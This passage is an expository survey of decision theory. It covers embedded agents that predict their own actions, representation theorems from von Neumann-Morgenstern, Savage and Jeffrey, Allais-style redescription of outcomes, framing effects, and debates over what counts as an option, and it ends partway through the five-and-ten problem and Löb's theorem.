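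Emmy can't learn as AIXI does, by eliminating complete environments from a collection. She can't store even one, so the true environment can't be in her collection, and she loses many of the guarantees that depend on its being there. A model inside the world can also change what it describes. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone who has to map the final route of an unfinished road but can't make an accurate map, because the builders look at each one and then build the road somewhere else.

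*Embedded Agency* also explains why the problem is easy to miss. When we write down a decision problem and ask which agent would do best in it, we have already divided the world into an agent and everything else, and that division is most of the work, according to the paper. The walker's table made the division for her by listing her options and what each would lead to, but Emmy has to make it herself. If she can work out from her own code which action she will take, it isn't obvious what she should mean by the result of taking another. The paper surveys such problems informally and doesn't offer a theory to replace the standard model.

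### Predicting one's own actions

Two papers from 2025 try to build part of a replacement. AIXI's hypotheses take the agent's actions as given, but in theirs each hypothesis produces the entire history, including those actions. Meulemans and colleagues call such a hypothesis a *universe*. An agent that reasons about universes learns from its own actions as well as its percepts, because an action is evidence about which universe the agent is in.

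For example, suppose the walker whose neighbour predicts her choice considers only two universes. In one, with a prior of 0.3, she takes the umbrella and the sprinkler runs. In the other, with a prior of 0.7, she leaves the umbrella at home and the sprinkler stays off. Taking the umbrella rules out the second universe, so she expects a utility of 7. Leaving it rules out the first, so she expects 10.

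Now suppose she keeps her beliefs about herself separate from her beliefs about the sprinkler, with the same 0.3 for taking the umbrella and for a running sprinkler. There are then four universes:

| | Sprinkler on | Sprinkler off |
|---|---|---|
| She takes the umbrella | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 |
| She leaves it | 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 |

She now learns nothing about the sprinkler from her action, and the expected utilities are 7.7 and 7.0, as in the original table. Meulemans and colleagues prove a general version of this for universes that give every possible history some probability. If the prior treats the agent's policy and the environment as independent, the agent behaves exactly like a standard one. They measure the dependence by *mutual information*, the amount we learn about one thing by learning another. It is zero for the four universes and about 0.88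 bits for the two.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, apply the idea to AIXI. Like AIXI, their agent, *joint AIXI*, gives more weight to simpler hypotheses, but each of its hypotheses generates actions and percepts together. They consider a very simple environment where each percept copies the agent's latest action. They prove that for some infinite sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI gives to the correct percepts falls to zero as the sequence goes on. This can't happen with AIXI's own prior, because one of its hypotheses is that percepts copy actions. That hypothesis is never wrong in this environment, so the probability of the correct percepts stays above a fixed positive number.

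The proof uses a sequence of actions picked to do as much harm as possible, which no computer program could produce. Wyeth and Hutter study this worst case because joint AIXI isn't among its own hypotheses, which makes it hard to prove anything useful about the actions it will take. They don't know whether it would ever choose the harmful ones. Their partial remedy is to rescale the probabilities of the next symbol at every step so that they add up to 1. Without rescaling, they can add up to less than 1 because some hypotheses stop producing output. With it, the agent learns to predict any deterministic computable environment, whatever actions it takes. Whether the same is true for environments that involve chance is still an open question.

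Meulemans and colleagues assume that the agent's prior has a *grain of truth*, meaning that it gives positive probability to the actual universe, including the agent's own policy. Joint AIXI's prior lacks this property. They prove that, under this assumption, the agent's predictions of both its actions and its percepts converge to the true probabilities with probability 1, even if the environment keeps changing, for example because it contains other learning agents.

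The assumption is hard to satisfy because the agent's policy depends on its prior. Adding the actual universe to the prior may change how the agent acts, which would in turn change the actual universe. To get around this, Meulemans and colleagues construct priors that cover all computable universes as well as universes containing agents that use the same kind of prior. One construction uses a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the device. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of reflective oracles but see a serious limitation in an earlier agent based on them, which has unlimited computing power.

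Accurate predictions don't guarantee good choices. Suppose an agent wrongly believes that any change in its habits would be disastrous. It never changes them, so it never discovers its mistake, and all its predictions about what actually happens can be correct. Meulemans and colleagues prove that any set of deterministic policies, however bad, can be an equilibrium of this kind if the agents have suitable beliefs. The same is true of standard agents, which don't predict their own actions, so self-prediction doesn't cause the problem.

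We also can't always tell from behavior which kind of agent we are looking at. Meulemans and colleagues note that for any embedded agent that plans optimally, we can construct a standard agent that behaves the same way. We give it a single environment, in which each percept has the probability that the embedded agent would assign to it after taking the action. In the umbrella case, both agents would leave the umbrella at home, but the standard agent would believe that carrying it turns the sprinkler on.

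The new hypotheses can describe events that AIXI's can't, such as an accident that damages the sorter's memory and changes how it acts from then on. But each history still alternates between an action from one fixed set and a percept from another, so someone has already decided which events count as the agent's actions. An earlier model by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring removes even this division and treats the agent as a collection of bits inside the computation that runs its world. Wyeth and Hutter discuss this model but aren't convinced that it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it makes so few assumptions.

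## How do preferences enter, and what counts as the same outcome?

The mail sorter's designer could give it any utility function she liked, but the walker with the umbrella has preferences of her own, so a theorist who wants to put numbers on them has to start from what she would choose. Decision theorists do this with *representation theorems*, which give conditions on an agent's preferences under which we can describe her as maximising expected utility. The main theorems differ in what the agent has to rank, and so in how much we can learn about her from the ranking.

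### Lotteries, acts and propositions

In the theory that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944, the agent ranks *lotteries*. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a stated probability for each, such as a 70 per cent chance of a dry walk and a 30 per cent chance of a soaking. In the usual version, her preferences must meet four conditions:

- She can compare any two lotteries.
- Her preferences are *transitive*: if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
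- If B lies between A and C in her ranking, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.
- If she prefers A to B, she still does when we replace each with a 10 per cent chance of it and add the same 90 per cent chance of something else to both.

The theorem then gives a utility function whose expected value ranks the lotteries as she does. The function is unique up to a positive linear transformation, so the 7 for using the umbrella is arbitrary by itself, but ratios of utility differences are the same on every permissible scale. The step from a soaking to using the umbrella is always 7/3 times as large as the step from using the umbrella to a dry walk with her hands free. The theorem doesn't determine how likely she thinks rain is, because the lotteries already include their probabilities.

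Leonard Savage's 1954 theory derives probabilities as well as utilities from preferences. His agent ranks *acts*, which are functions from states to outcomes. If she prefers a bet that pays £10 if it stays dry to one that pays £10 if it rains, Savage infers that she thinks dry weather is more likely. With enough bets of this kind, her preferences determine a single probability for each event and a utility function that is again unique up to a positive linear transformation.

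The inference works only if £10 is worth the same to her in both kinds of weather. *Decision Problems* explains that Savage therefore requires an outcome to be equally desirable in every state in which it occurs. He handles apparent exceptions by describing outcomes in more detail, until the descriptions include everything that matters to the agent. He also requires that her act not affect how likely the states are.

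The philosopher Richard Jeffrey dropped the division into states, acts and outcomes. His agent ranks *propositions*, such as "it rains" or "I take the umbrella". If a proposition p can come true in several mutually exclusive ways p₁, p₂ and so on, its desirability is

Des(p) = sum over i of Des(pᵢ) × P(pᵢ | p)

She can take the umbrella in rain or in dry weather. If her choice gives no evidence about the weather, the desirability of taking it equals its expected utility of 7.7. The formula uses conditional probabilities, so it also applies when her choice is evidence about the state, as with the neighbour's sprinkler. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, stresses another advantage, *partition invariance*, which means that the desirability of p is the same however finely we divide the ways it can come true.

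This flexibility gives Jeffrey's theory a weaker uniqueness result, which the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved. Suppose the walker thinks she is equally likely to take the umbrella or leave it. Without changing her preferences, we can multiply each case's probability by its utility plus 10, rescale the results to add up to 1, and replace each utility u with 20u / (u + 10).

| | Utility | Probability | New utility | New probability |
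|---|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella, rain | 7 | 0.15 | 8.24 | 0.147 |
| Umbrella, no rain | 8 | 0.35 | 8.89 | 0.363 |
| No umbrella, rain | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.086 |
| No umbrella, no rain | 10 | 0.35 | 10 | 0.403 |

Any proposition that had desirability m now has desirability 20m / (m + 10), which rises whenever m rises, so the ranking of propositions is the same. Taking the umbrella still ranks above leaving it, with a desirability of 8.70 against 8.24. But the new desirabilities are not a positive linear transformation of the old ones, and the probabilities are different too. Rain had probability 0.3 whether or not she took the umbrella, and now has probability 0.29 if she takes it and 0.18 if she leaves it. So we can't tell from her preferences among these propositions whether she regards her choice as evidence about the weather. Such alternative probabilities and desirabilities are ruled out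 only if desirabilities have neither an upper nor a lower bound.

### Separating belief from value

Savage's theory yields a single probability function, which seems to avoid the problem. Karni (2008) argues in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* that this uniqueness depends on a convention.

Suppose we multiply the probability of each state s by any positive number c(s), rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1, and divide every utility in state s by c(s). The multiplication and division cancel in each term of the expected utility, so the only effect is from the rescaling, which divides the expected utility of every act by the same number.

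For example, let Ann be the walker from the umbrella table. With c = 7/3 for rain and c = 1 for no rain, her probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7 become 0.7 and 0.7, which rescale to 0.5 and 0.5. Her utilities in the rain fall from 7 and 0 to 3 and 0. A different woman, Beth, has these new probabilities and utilities.

| | Ann: rain (0.3) | Ann: no rain (0.7) | Ann: expected utility | Beth: rain (0.5) | Beth: no rain (0.5) | Beth: expected utility |
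|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 7 | 8 | 7.7 | 3 | 8 | 5.5 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 10 | 7.0 | 0 | 10 | 5.0 |

Beth's expected utility for every act, including bets, is Ann's divided by 1.4. Suppose winning £10 is worth 7 to Ann in any weather and winning nothing is worth 0. She values a £10 bet on rain at 2.1 and a £10 bet on dry weather at 4.9. Beth thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely, but the money is worth only 3 to her in the rain and 7 in dry weather, so she values the bets at 1.5 and 3.5. Both women bet on dry weather. Savage's method would assign each of them a probability of 0.3 for rain, which is right for Ann but wrong for Beth.

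Ann and Beth will still agree about every act after any forecast. If the weather service forecasts rain, for example, Ann's probability of rain rises to 0.72 and Beth's to 0.86, but the ratio of their expected utilities is the same for every act.

Savage's method selects Ann's numbers because it assumes that a *constant act*, one with the same outcome in every state, also has the same utility in every state. Karni points out that this assumption doesn't follow from Savage's axioms and that no choice among acts could refute it. The assumption is also awkward to state for problems in which each state specifies what every available action leads to. A constant act can then assign a state an outcome that the state rules out, as Schipper (2016) notes in *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty*.

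One could ask Ann and Beth how likely they think rain is, but economists who want to infer beliefs from choices alone need another kind of choice. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) adds a second ranking, of lotteries whose prizes specify both a state and an outcome. Ann is indifferent between "£10 and rain" and "£10 and no rain", while Beth prefers the second. With both rankings, the theory can recover a probability function even when utility depends on the state. But nobody can control the weather to award these prizes, so Beth's choices between the lotteries may have to be hypothetical.

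Karni's own solution uses actions that affect how likely the states are. In one example, a patient gets the result of a cholesterol test, then chooses a diet and an insurance policy. Suppose some policy would compensate her exactly enough to leave her equally well off with or without a heart attack. Under that policy, a worrying test result would give her no extra reason to diet. We could therefore identify the policy from her choices and use it instead of Savage's convention to separate her beliefs from her values. Karni cites work on insurance showing that this separation matters in practice. An insurer who attributes the wrong probabilities and utilities to a customer can predict her present choices correctly and still misjudge how she will respond to new information. The insurer may then offer her a policy that she accepts but that doesn't give her the intended incentives.

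### Allais and the description of nothing

Ann and Beth agree on what the outcomes are, but the French economist Maurice Allais devised choices in which the outcomes themselves are disputed. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self* gives a version with prizes of $500,000 and $2,500,000. We can present it as a draw from 100 numbered tickets.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
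| F | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| G | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| H | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| I | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

People choose between F and G, and then between H and I. Many choose F, because it guarantees a fortune, and I, because an 11 per cent chance and a 10 per cent chance seem nearly the same and the prize in I is five times as big. But no utilities for the three amounts make both choices maximise expected utility. Choosing F requires

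0.11 × U($500,000) > 0.10 × U($2,500,000) + 0.01 × U($0)

and choosing I requires the reverse. The table shows why. Tickets 12–100 pay the same in F as in G, and the same in H as in I, so they can't favour either option. On the other eleven tickets, F is identical to H and G is identical to I.

When Savage first met Allais's problem, he violated the principle that a choice should not depend on states in which both options have the same outcome. Tversky and Kahneman call this principle *cancellation*. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden recount in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* that Savage then convinced himself he had made an error. Other theorists gave up the principle instead.

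We can also keep both the choices and the principle by treating the two zeros in the table as different outcomes, if the person choosing minds the difference between them. Someone who chooses G and draws ticket 1 gets nothing after passing up a sure $500,000. If she chooses I and draws ticket 1, she also gets nothing, but she had no sure prize to pass up.

Suppose her utilities are 0 for nothing, 10 for $500,000 and 12 for $2,500,000. If getting nothing is the same outcome in every gamble, F is worth 10 and G is worth 10.1, while H is worth 1.1 and I is worth 1.2, so she should choose G and I. Now suppose that getting nothing after passing up a sure $500,000 has a utility of −20. G is then worth 9.9, so she should choose F and I. With these utilities, redescribing the outcome justifies choosing F over G only if regret would lower her utility below an ordinary zero by more than $500,000 would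 raise it above zero. Someone who chose F without minding the regret that much couldn't use this defence.

The same pattern appears with much smaller prizes. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, offered 77 people either a sure $30 or an 80 per cent chance of $45, and 78 per cent took the sure $30. They offered another 81 people either a 25 per cent chance of $30 or a 20 per cent chance of $45. Dividing both probabilities by four shouldn't change which option an expected utility maximiser prefers, but 58 per cent of the second group chose the chance of $45. It is harder to believe that missing a sure $30 is a disaster, although less regret is needed to explain these choices.

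### Limits on redescription

John Broome's worry about ever finer descriptions of outcomes starts from the example of Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. This violates transitivity. Maurice explains that cities bore him and mountains frighten him, but that staying at home would be cowardly if he had turned down mountaineering to do it. He therefore distinguishes staying at home as a coward from staying at home without being one, and ranks the four outcomes in a consistent order:

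home without cowardice > Rome > mountaineering > home with cowardice

Most people find this reasonable. But *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* compares Maurice with an investor called Herb, who only wants a high return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the thought of buying Fiat when he could have bought Volkswagen. He can split "Fiat" into "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen", rank the first at the top and the second at the bottom, and claim to be as consistent as Maurice. Anyone with cyclical preferences can do the same. Transitivity would then rule out no preferences, and a theory that requires only consistency would have no content.

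Broome argues that we should distinguish two outcomes only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Alternatively, we can let the agent distinguish whatever outcomes he likes, but require him to be indifferent between those that don't differ in this way. Either rule could exclude Herb. But accepting either one means giving up David Hume's view that no preference is irrational by itself.

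The rule is also hard to apply. In the article about Herb, Nenad Filipović imagines that Maurice would feel silly if he refused to go mountaineering and then watched a documentary about mountains at home. To decide whether feeling silly makes staying at home a different outcome, we need to know whether it makes the outcome worse in a way that can justify a preference, which is what the rule was supposed to tell us. Even the original Maurice example is unclear. Filipović reads Broome as allowing us to distinguish the two ways of staying at home if staying at home really would be cowardly, whereas Mamou takes the same rule to imply that they are one outcome.

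James Dreier tries to do without a list of good reasons. He asks Maurice to compare things he could never choose between, such as mountaineering and "staying at home when the alternative was Rome". If Maurice's ranking is consistent, he must prefer staying at home in this sense to mountaineering. If he had failed to notice that his preferences were circular, he might not. Dreier's request isn't unusual, because Savage's theory also depends on preferences that no real choice could express, since constant acts are rarely available. But Filipović replies that Herb can pass the test too, by preferring Fiat-instead-of-Renault to Volkswagen.

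Mamou thinks Broome is asking decision theory to do something outside its scope. On his view, we assume that a table includes everything the agent cares about. Maurice is inconsistent if the three-outcome table is complete but not if the four-outcome table is, in which case the theory is being applied to "a different Maurice, in a different decision problem". Mamou proposes a separate theory of representation to determine which table is right, but doesn't supply one. Filipović objects that if the agent's own concerns determine what the table includes, Herb's table will include the alternatives too. He prefers to leave the outcomes as they are and accept that transitivity is required in some domains but not in others.

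Jeffrey's theory is partition invariant, meaning that its advice doesn't depend on how finely we divide a proposition. It can explain all three of Maurice's choices with one set of desirabilities. Suppose the four outcomes in his ranking have desirabilities of 10, 6, 4 and 2. The desirability of "I stay at home" is then an average of 10 and 2, weighted by the probabilities that staying at home is innocent or cowardly. When the alternative is Rome, he is sure it is innocent, so the average is 10. When the alternative is mountaineering, he is sure it is cowardly, so the average is 2. Herb can use the same method, however, and Mamou concludes that partition invariance doesn't tell us whether Maurice is rational.

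None of these replies gives a purely formal rule that allows Maurice's ranking and rules out Herb's, and such a rule seems unlikely because the two rankings have the same form. We can still test whether a redescription is true of someone. If cowardice explains Maurice's choices, it should also affect what he does when a friend dares him to swim in a cold lake. A description invented for one cycle of choices won't predict any others. This test is enough for an observer who wants to know Maurice's preferences, but it doesn't show that someone with Herb's sincere and stable hatreds is irrational.

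### One problem in two wordings

Maurice defends himself by splitting one outcome into two. Psychologists have the opposite worry, that people treat one outcome as two when it is worded in two ways. In their 1981 paper, Tversky and Kahneman define a decision problem by its options, its possible outcomes and the probability of each outcome given each option. A *frame* is the decision-maker's conception of all three, and one problem can have several frames.

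One group of 152 people heard that a disease would probably kill 600 people, and chose between two programs. Under program A, 200 people would be saved. Under program B, there was a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 per cent chose A and 28 per cent chose B. Another 155 people heard the same story with the programs described differently. Under program C, 400 people would die. Under program D, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22 per cent of this group chose C, and 78 per cent chose D.

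If 200 of the 600 are saved, 400 die, so A and C appear to be the same program, as do B and D. Tversky and Kahneman therefore call the two problems effectively identical. Mamou replies that people are inconsistent only if "be saved" and "not die" are equivalent descriptions for them. The wording of A also leaves the fate of the other 400 unstated. Still, it would be odd for someone who had seen both versions together to insist that the difference between being saved and not dying was a good reason to change policy.

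Tversky and Kahneman use this kind of reflection as the test in their later paper on rational choice. If the decision-maker would, on reflection, regard two descriptions as descriptions of the same problem, they should lead her to the same choice even when she doesn't reflect. The test relies on the agent's own judgement rather than a list of respectable reasons, so Maurice can keep his distinction, and Herb probably can too.

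The results are more ambiguous for a two-stage game in the 1981 paper. A player has a 75 per cent chance of leaving with nothing at the first stage. If she reaches the second, she gets either a sure $30 or an 80 per cent chance of $45, and she must choose between them before the game starts. Her choice is therefore between an overall 25 per cent chance of $30 and an overall 20 per cent chance of $45. When people were offered those chances as single gambles, 58 per cent preferred the $45, but of 85 people offered the game, 74 per cent chose the $30. Tversky and Kahneman attribute this to an illusion of certainty. A defender of redescription could answer that a player who reaches the second stage and loses knows she gave up a sure $30, whereas someone who loses a single gamble doesn't. If that knowledge matters to her, the game and the single gamble have different outcomes, and choosing differently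 in the two doesn't violate invariance.

No such reply seems available for another of their experiments. They asked 150 people to make two choices together:

- a sure gain of $240, or a 25 per cent chance of gaining $1,000
- a sure loss of $750, or a 75 per cent chance of losing $1,000

Most people, 73 per cent, chose the sure gain and the risky loss. Together these give a 25 per cent chance of winning $240 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $760. The reverse combination, which only 3 per cent chose, gives a 25 per cent chance of winning $250 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $750, which is $10 better either way. When the experimenters showed another 86 people the combined amounts, all of them chose the better combination. The people who had picked the worse one were very surprised to learn that they had, which suggests that they regarded the two presentations as the same problem all along.

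### Holding preferences fixed

To change the information or the options in the umbrella problem without changing Ann's preferences, we have to describe her outcomes at the same level of detail in both versions. If "soaked" covers every soaking in the old problem, it can't become "soaked after ignoring a forecast" in the new one unless we check whether she made that distinction before.

We also have to keep Ann's utilities, up to one positive linear transformation for the whole table. Adding a separate constant to each column doesn't change which option is best for her, as long as what she does doesn't affect the weather, but multiplying the columns by different numbers can. If Ann had Beth's utilities and the probability of rain stayed at 0.3, taking the umbrella would be worth 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 8 = 6.5 and leaving it would be worth 7.0, so she would leave it at home.

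Ranking all the same acts in the same order is also not enough to make two people's decision problems the same. Ann and Beth rank them identically, but suppose each has her umbrella with her and a company offers to guarantee dry weather for a fee that lowers either woman's utility on a dry day by 1, from 8 to 7. Ann declines because walking without the guarantee is already worth 7.7 to her. Beth pays the fee because walking without it is worth only 5.5 to her.

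## What counts as an option?

Ann's table has two rows, taking the umbrella and leaving it at home. Most decision theory starts from such a list without explaining where it comes from, and *Options as mentalia* (2026) describes philosophical work on the subject as scarce. But the list can be wrong even when the agent's preferences are clear. In *Objects of Choice*, Schwarz (2020) imagines an agent who thinks she can do A or B but can actually do A or C, where B and C would both be better than A. We can't sensibly advise her to do B, because it's impossible, but we can hardly call her irrational for not choosing C when she doesn't know it's available.

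### Doing, trying and deciding

Treating bodily actions, the obvious candidates, as options can leave out the risk that an agent will fail to perform them. *Consistency in Choice and Credence* (Hedden 2012) gives the example of Jane, a hiker who reaches a fast creek. She is able to ford it but doubts that she is. Suppose getting across is worth 10 to her, turning back is worth 6, being swept away is worth −20, and she gives herself a 70 per cent chance of getting across if she tries. Fording the creek entails getting across it, so the expected utility of fording is 10, and she should apparently wade in. This calculation leaves out the risk of being swept away. If we instead evaluate her *decision* to ford, the expected utility is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1, which is less than 6, so she should turn back.

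If an agent's options are only the actions she knows she can perform, two agents with exactly the same beliefs and desires can have different options. Suppose Jane and her twin are two such agents, and each is confident that she can ford the creek in front of her, but the twin would fail. Only Jane knows that she can ford her creek, since nobody can know something false. Fording would then be an option only for Jane, and the two would get different advice, although neither could tell which of them she was.

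In Jeffrey's theory, options are propositions, but every proposition has a desirability, even "someone discovered a cure for cancer two weeks ago", so Jeffrey counts only those that the agent can make true. Schwarz shows that this is still too generous, because a proposition the agent can make true may contain information she doesn't have. Someone might find a blueberry that, for all she knows, is a poisonous tutsan berry. By eating it she would make it true that she eats a blueberry, and that proposition rules out poisoning. Schwarz's *What are our options?* adds that anyone who raises her hand makes it true that she raises her hand and Caesar crossed the Rubicon.

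Savage's functions from states to outcomes avoid this, because the row for eating the berry lists what happens in both cases. Jane's table needs a column in which the current is too strong. If she leaves it out because she overestimates herself, the table will favour fording. Savage's agent also ranks functions that nobody could perform, such as getting across however strong the current is. These functions are useful for measuring the agent's beliefs, but if she could choose among them, she would always choose that one. So Savage's theory also needs a separate list of the available functions.

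Hedden concludes that an agent's options are the decisions she can make. He wants options to meet three conditions: the agent must be able to take them, she must believe that she can, and anyone with the same beliefs and desires must have the same options. He thinks only decisions can meet all three. His proposal also takes into account the bad effects of deciding. In one of his examples, a man would like to skip church but believes that God punishes people who decide to stay at home and spares those who oversleep. Suppose church is worth 6 to him, an unpunished morning at home 10 and a punished one −20. If he stays at home, there is a 90 per cent chance that he has overslept, so "staying at home" is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7, which is more than church. But he can choose to stay at home only by *deciding* to, and that is worth −20.

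*Options Must Be External* (Koon 2020) argues that nothing can satisfy Hedden's conditions. Whatever Jane's state of mind, there could be someone in exactly the same state whom lightning kills an instant later. That person can't do anything, so if options require ability, she has no options. If options also depend only on the agent's state of mind, Jane has no options either. Koon still requires ability but lets options depend on the world outside the mind, so bodily movements can count as options again.

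Hedden had considered a similar threat, a demon who strikes people down when they are about to make a certain decision. He replied that the demands of rationality don't apply to someone such a demon obstructs. Koon's counterexample is a man who could invest his savings, buy lottery tickets or jump into a woodchipper, but an imp is ready to stop him from investing. If he jumped into the woodchipper, we would still call him irrational. Koon seems right that Hedden's conditions can't all hold, but they also serve different purposes. Predicting what Jane will try requires the options she believes she has, while working out how well she could do requires the ones she really has.

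Schwarz has another objection to treating decisions as options, based on Jeffrey's example of a marksman who can hold his rifle in thousands of slightly different ways. "He decides to shoot at the target" describes all of them. We could tell them apart by the forces in his joints, but he doesn't know what those are. If we offered him a prize for deciding on one exact set of forces, he wouldn't know how to win it.

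Schwarz's solution is to give each internal state that controls an agent's behaviour a label in the agent's probability function. The label describes nothing, and the agent learns from experience what tends to follow it. For example, a robot might give a probability of 0.8 to moving left after a certain motor command, then lower it to 0.5 when it learns that the floor is slippery. The robot can be wrong about what the command will do without being wrong about its options. The labels don't exclude demons, so Schwarz also restricts decision theory to agents with full control over their decisions. He accepts that ordinary descriptions are usually good enough. "Take the umbrella" can stay in Ann's table because her chance of failing to pick it up is too small to matter.

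### Professor Procrastinate

A policy can also be an option. When Ann planned to leave her umbrella at home only after a sunny forecast, we assumed that she would follow the plan once she heard the forecast. A designer can write such a plan into a program, but a person who makes one for herself may be wrong about what she will do later.

Jackson and Pargetter (1986), in *Oughts, options, and actualism*, discuss the best-known case. An editor invites Professor Procrastinate to review a book. He is the best person for the job and is able to do it, but if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write the review. We can give the possibilities these values:

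| What he does | Value |
|---|---|
| Accepts and writes the review | 10 |
| Declines, and someone else writes one | 6 |
| Accepts and never writes | 0 |

If his options are accepting and declining, he should decline, because accepting would lead to 0. If his options are the three rows of the table, he should accept and write.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics*, the resulting debate is about which acts are relevant options, and in particular whether what an agent would freely do affects what he ought to do. *Actualists* say it does, so the invited reviewer ought to decline. *Possibilists* say he ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best course of action open to him, even though nobody will review the book if he accepts and then behaves as usual.

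Jackson and Pargetter are actualists, but they accept both that Professor Procrastinate ought to decline the review and that he ought to accept and write it. He can't do both, yet they hold that no ethical theory should make it impossible for someone to do everything he ought. Their answer, quoted in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), is that he ought to decline only because he wouldn't write the review if he accepted. If he did accept and write it, it would no longer be true that he ought to decline, so he would have done everything he ought. They also distinguish evaluating options from selecting a set of options. *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) reproduces a passage in which they say that the selection depends on exactly which question we want to answer.

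Hedden points out that this answer doesn't help with advice based on the professor's beliefs. The professor believes now that he wouldn't write the review, and nothing he does later will change what he believes now. Hedden instead treats the decisions the professor can make today as his options. If the professor gives himself a 10 per cent chance of writing, deciding to accept is worth 0.1 × 10 = 1 and deciding to decline is worth 6. Deciding to accept and write may not even be possible, since the philosopher Michael Bratman holds that we can't decide to do something we believe we won't do. If it is possible, it is worth little more than deciding to accept, because the professor expects not to carry it out. So he should decide to decline, and there is no conflicting advice. We can still criticise him for being weak-willed, or for expecting to fail without good evidence.

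Hedden's answer seems right for the professor's own choice, and it shows when "accept and write" is a single option. Accepting is worth 10p, where p is his chance of writing the review once he has decided to accept, so accepting is better than declining when p is above 0.6. If the review is already in his drawer, p is close to 1 and one decision settles both steps. If the review will take months, accepting and writing are separate choices, and he can make only the first today. For an engineer building a mechanical professor, "accept and write" is a single option even if the work will take months.

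### Programs as objects of choice

Savage's agent can have a policy as an option, but only after someone has listed the states and outcomes. Blume and colleagues start with instructions instead. Their agent has a finite list of *primitive choices*, such as "take the umbrella", and a finite list of *tests*, which are yes-or-no questions about the world. She combines them into programs of the form

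if *test* then *choice* else *choice*

where each choice can itself be another program. "If the forecast is sunny, then leave the umbrella, else take it" is one of Ann's options. With n basic tests there are 2ⁿ possible combinations of answers, and every program assigns a primitive choice to each combination.

The agent's preferences among programs must satisfy certain axioms. The most important is a version of *cancellation*, which is different from the principle Tversky and Kahneman called by that name. The reverse of Ann's program takes the umbrella after a sunny forecast and leaves it otherwise. Whatever the forecast, one of these two programs takes the umbrella and the other leaves it. The same is true of "always take" and "always leave". So if Ann likes her program at least as much as "always take", she must like "always leave" at least as much as the reverse program. Her expected utilities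 meet this condition because each pair adds up to 14.7. Her program is worth about 8.4 and its reverse about 6.3, while "always take" is worth 7.7 and "always leave" 7.0.

Blume and colleagues prove that if an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, there are states, outcomes, probabilities and utilities for which the agent maximises expected utility. The proof also shows how to read each program as one of Savage's functions. An observer who doesn't know the states or outcomes can therefore still check whether the agent maximises expected utility.

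This allows two descriptions of one medical choice to be different options. Blume and colleagues discuss an experiment in which people chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. The share who preferred radiation was 18 per cent when the experimenters reported the number of survivors and 44 per cent when they reported the same figures as deaths. "If 68 of 100 surgical patients are alive after a year, operate" and "if 32 of 100 have died, operate" are different programs. An agent must be indifferent between them only if her *theory*, the set of tests she takes to be true in every state, includes the fact that 68 survivors out of 100 means 32 deaths. Someone who hasn't made this connection can prefer one to the other without violating any axiom.

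The modeller still has to supply the primitive choices and the tests. If Jane's list includes "ford the creek", her doubts can appear in the derived states as cases in which that choice ends badly. But we can't determine from the axioms whether she is able to ford it, or whether the list omits something she could do.

### How can a deterministic program have options?

A deterministic program seems to have no options, because its code and inputs determine the one action it will perform. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, ask which other actions the program "could have taken", then set that question aside and ask how to evaluate those actions.

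On Schwarz's account of ability, an act is available to an agent if some variation in her beliefs and desires would lead to a decision that brings the act about. A hiker at a junction can turn left or right because her direction depends on what she believes and wants, whereas someone who falls out of a helicopter will hit the ground whatever she wants. A chess program that is certain to move its bishop could have moved its knight in this sense, because it would have done so if it had evaluated the positions differently.

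It is harder to say what would happen if the program took an option that it won't take. If it knows it won't, the option has probability zero, and the formula for conditional probability gives 0/0. Demski and Garrabrant show that a program which uses logical proof instead can go wrong in a stranger way. In their *five-and-ten problem*, an agent can take $5 or $10 and wants only money. There are two programs, and each can refer to the other's code:

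- The universe returns 10 if the agent returns 10, and 5 if the agent returns 5.
- The agent spends some time searching for proofs of statements of the form "if the agent returns 5, the universe returns x, and if the agent returns 10, the universe returns y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it returns 5. Otherwise it returns 10.

It looks as though the agent will find no such proof and take the $10. But if the search is long enough, it always takes the $5. In logic, "if p, then q" is false only when p is true and q is false, so it is true whenever p is false. Now let S be the statement "if the agent returns 5, the universe returns 5, and if the agent returns 10, the universe returns 0". The argument goes as follows:

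1. Suppose S has a proof. A long enough search finds it, and the agent returns 5 because 5 is greater than 0.
2. The universe then returns 5, so the first half of S is true.
3. The agent doesn't return 10, so the second half of S is true as well.
4. Therefore, if S has a proof, S is true. The agent's proof system can establish this from the code of the two programs.
5. By Löb's theorem, S has a proof.
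6. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Without step 5, S might have no proof, in which case the agent would take the $10. Löb's theorem (1955) rules this out. Under the theorem, a system that can reason about its own proofs can prove S if it can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true".

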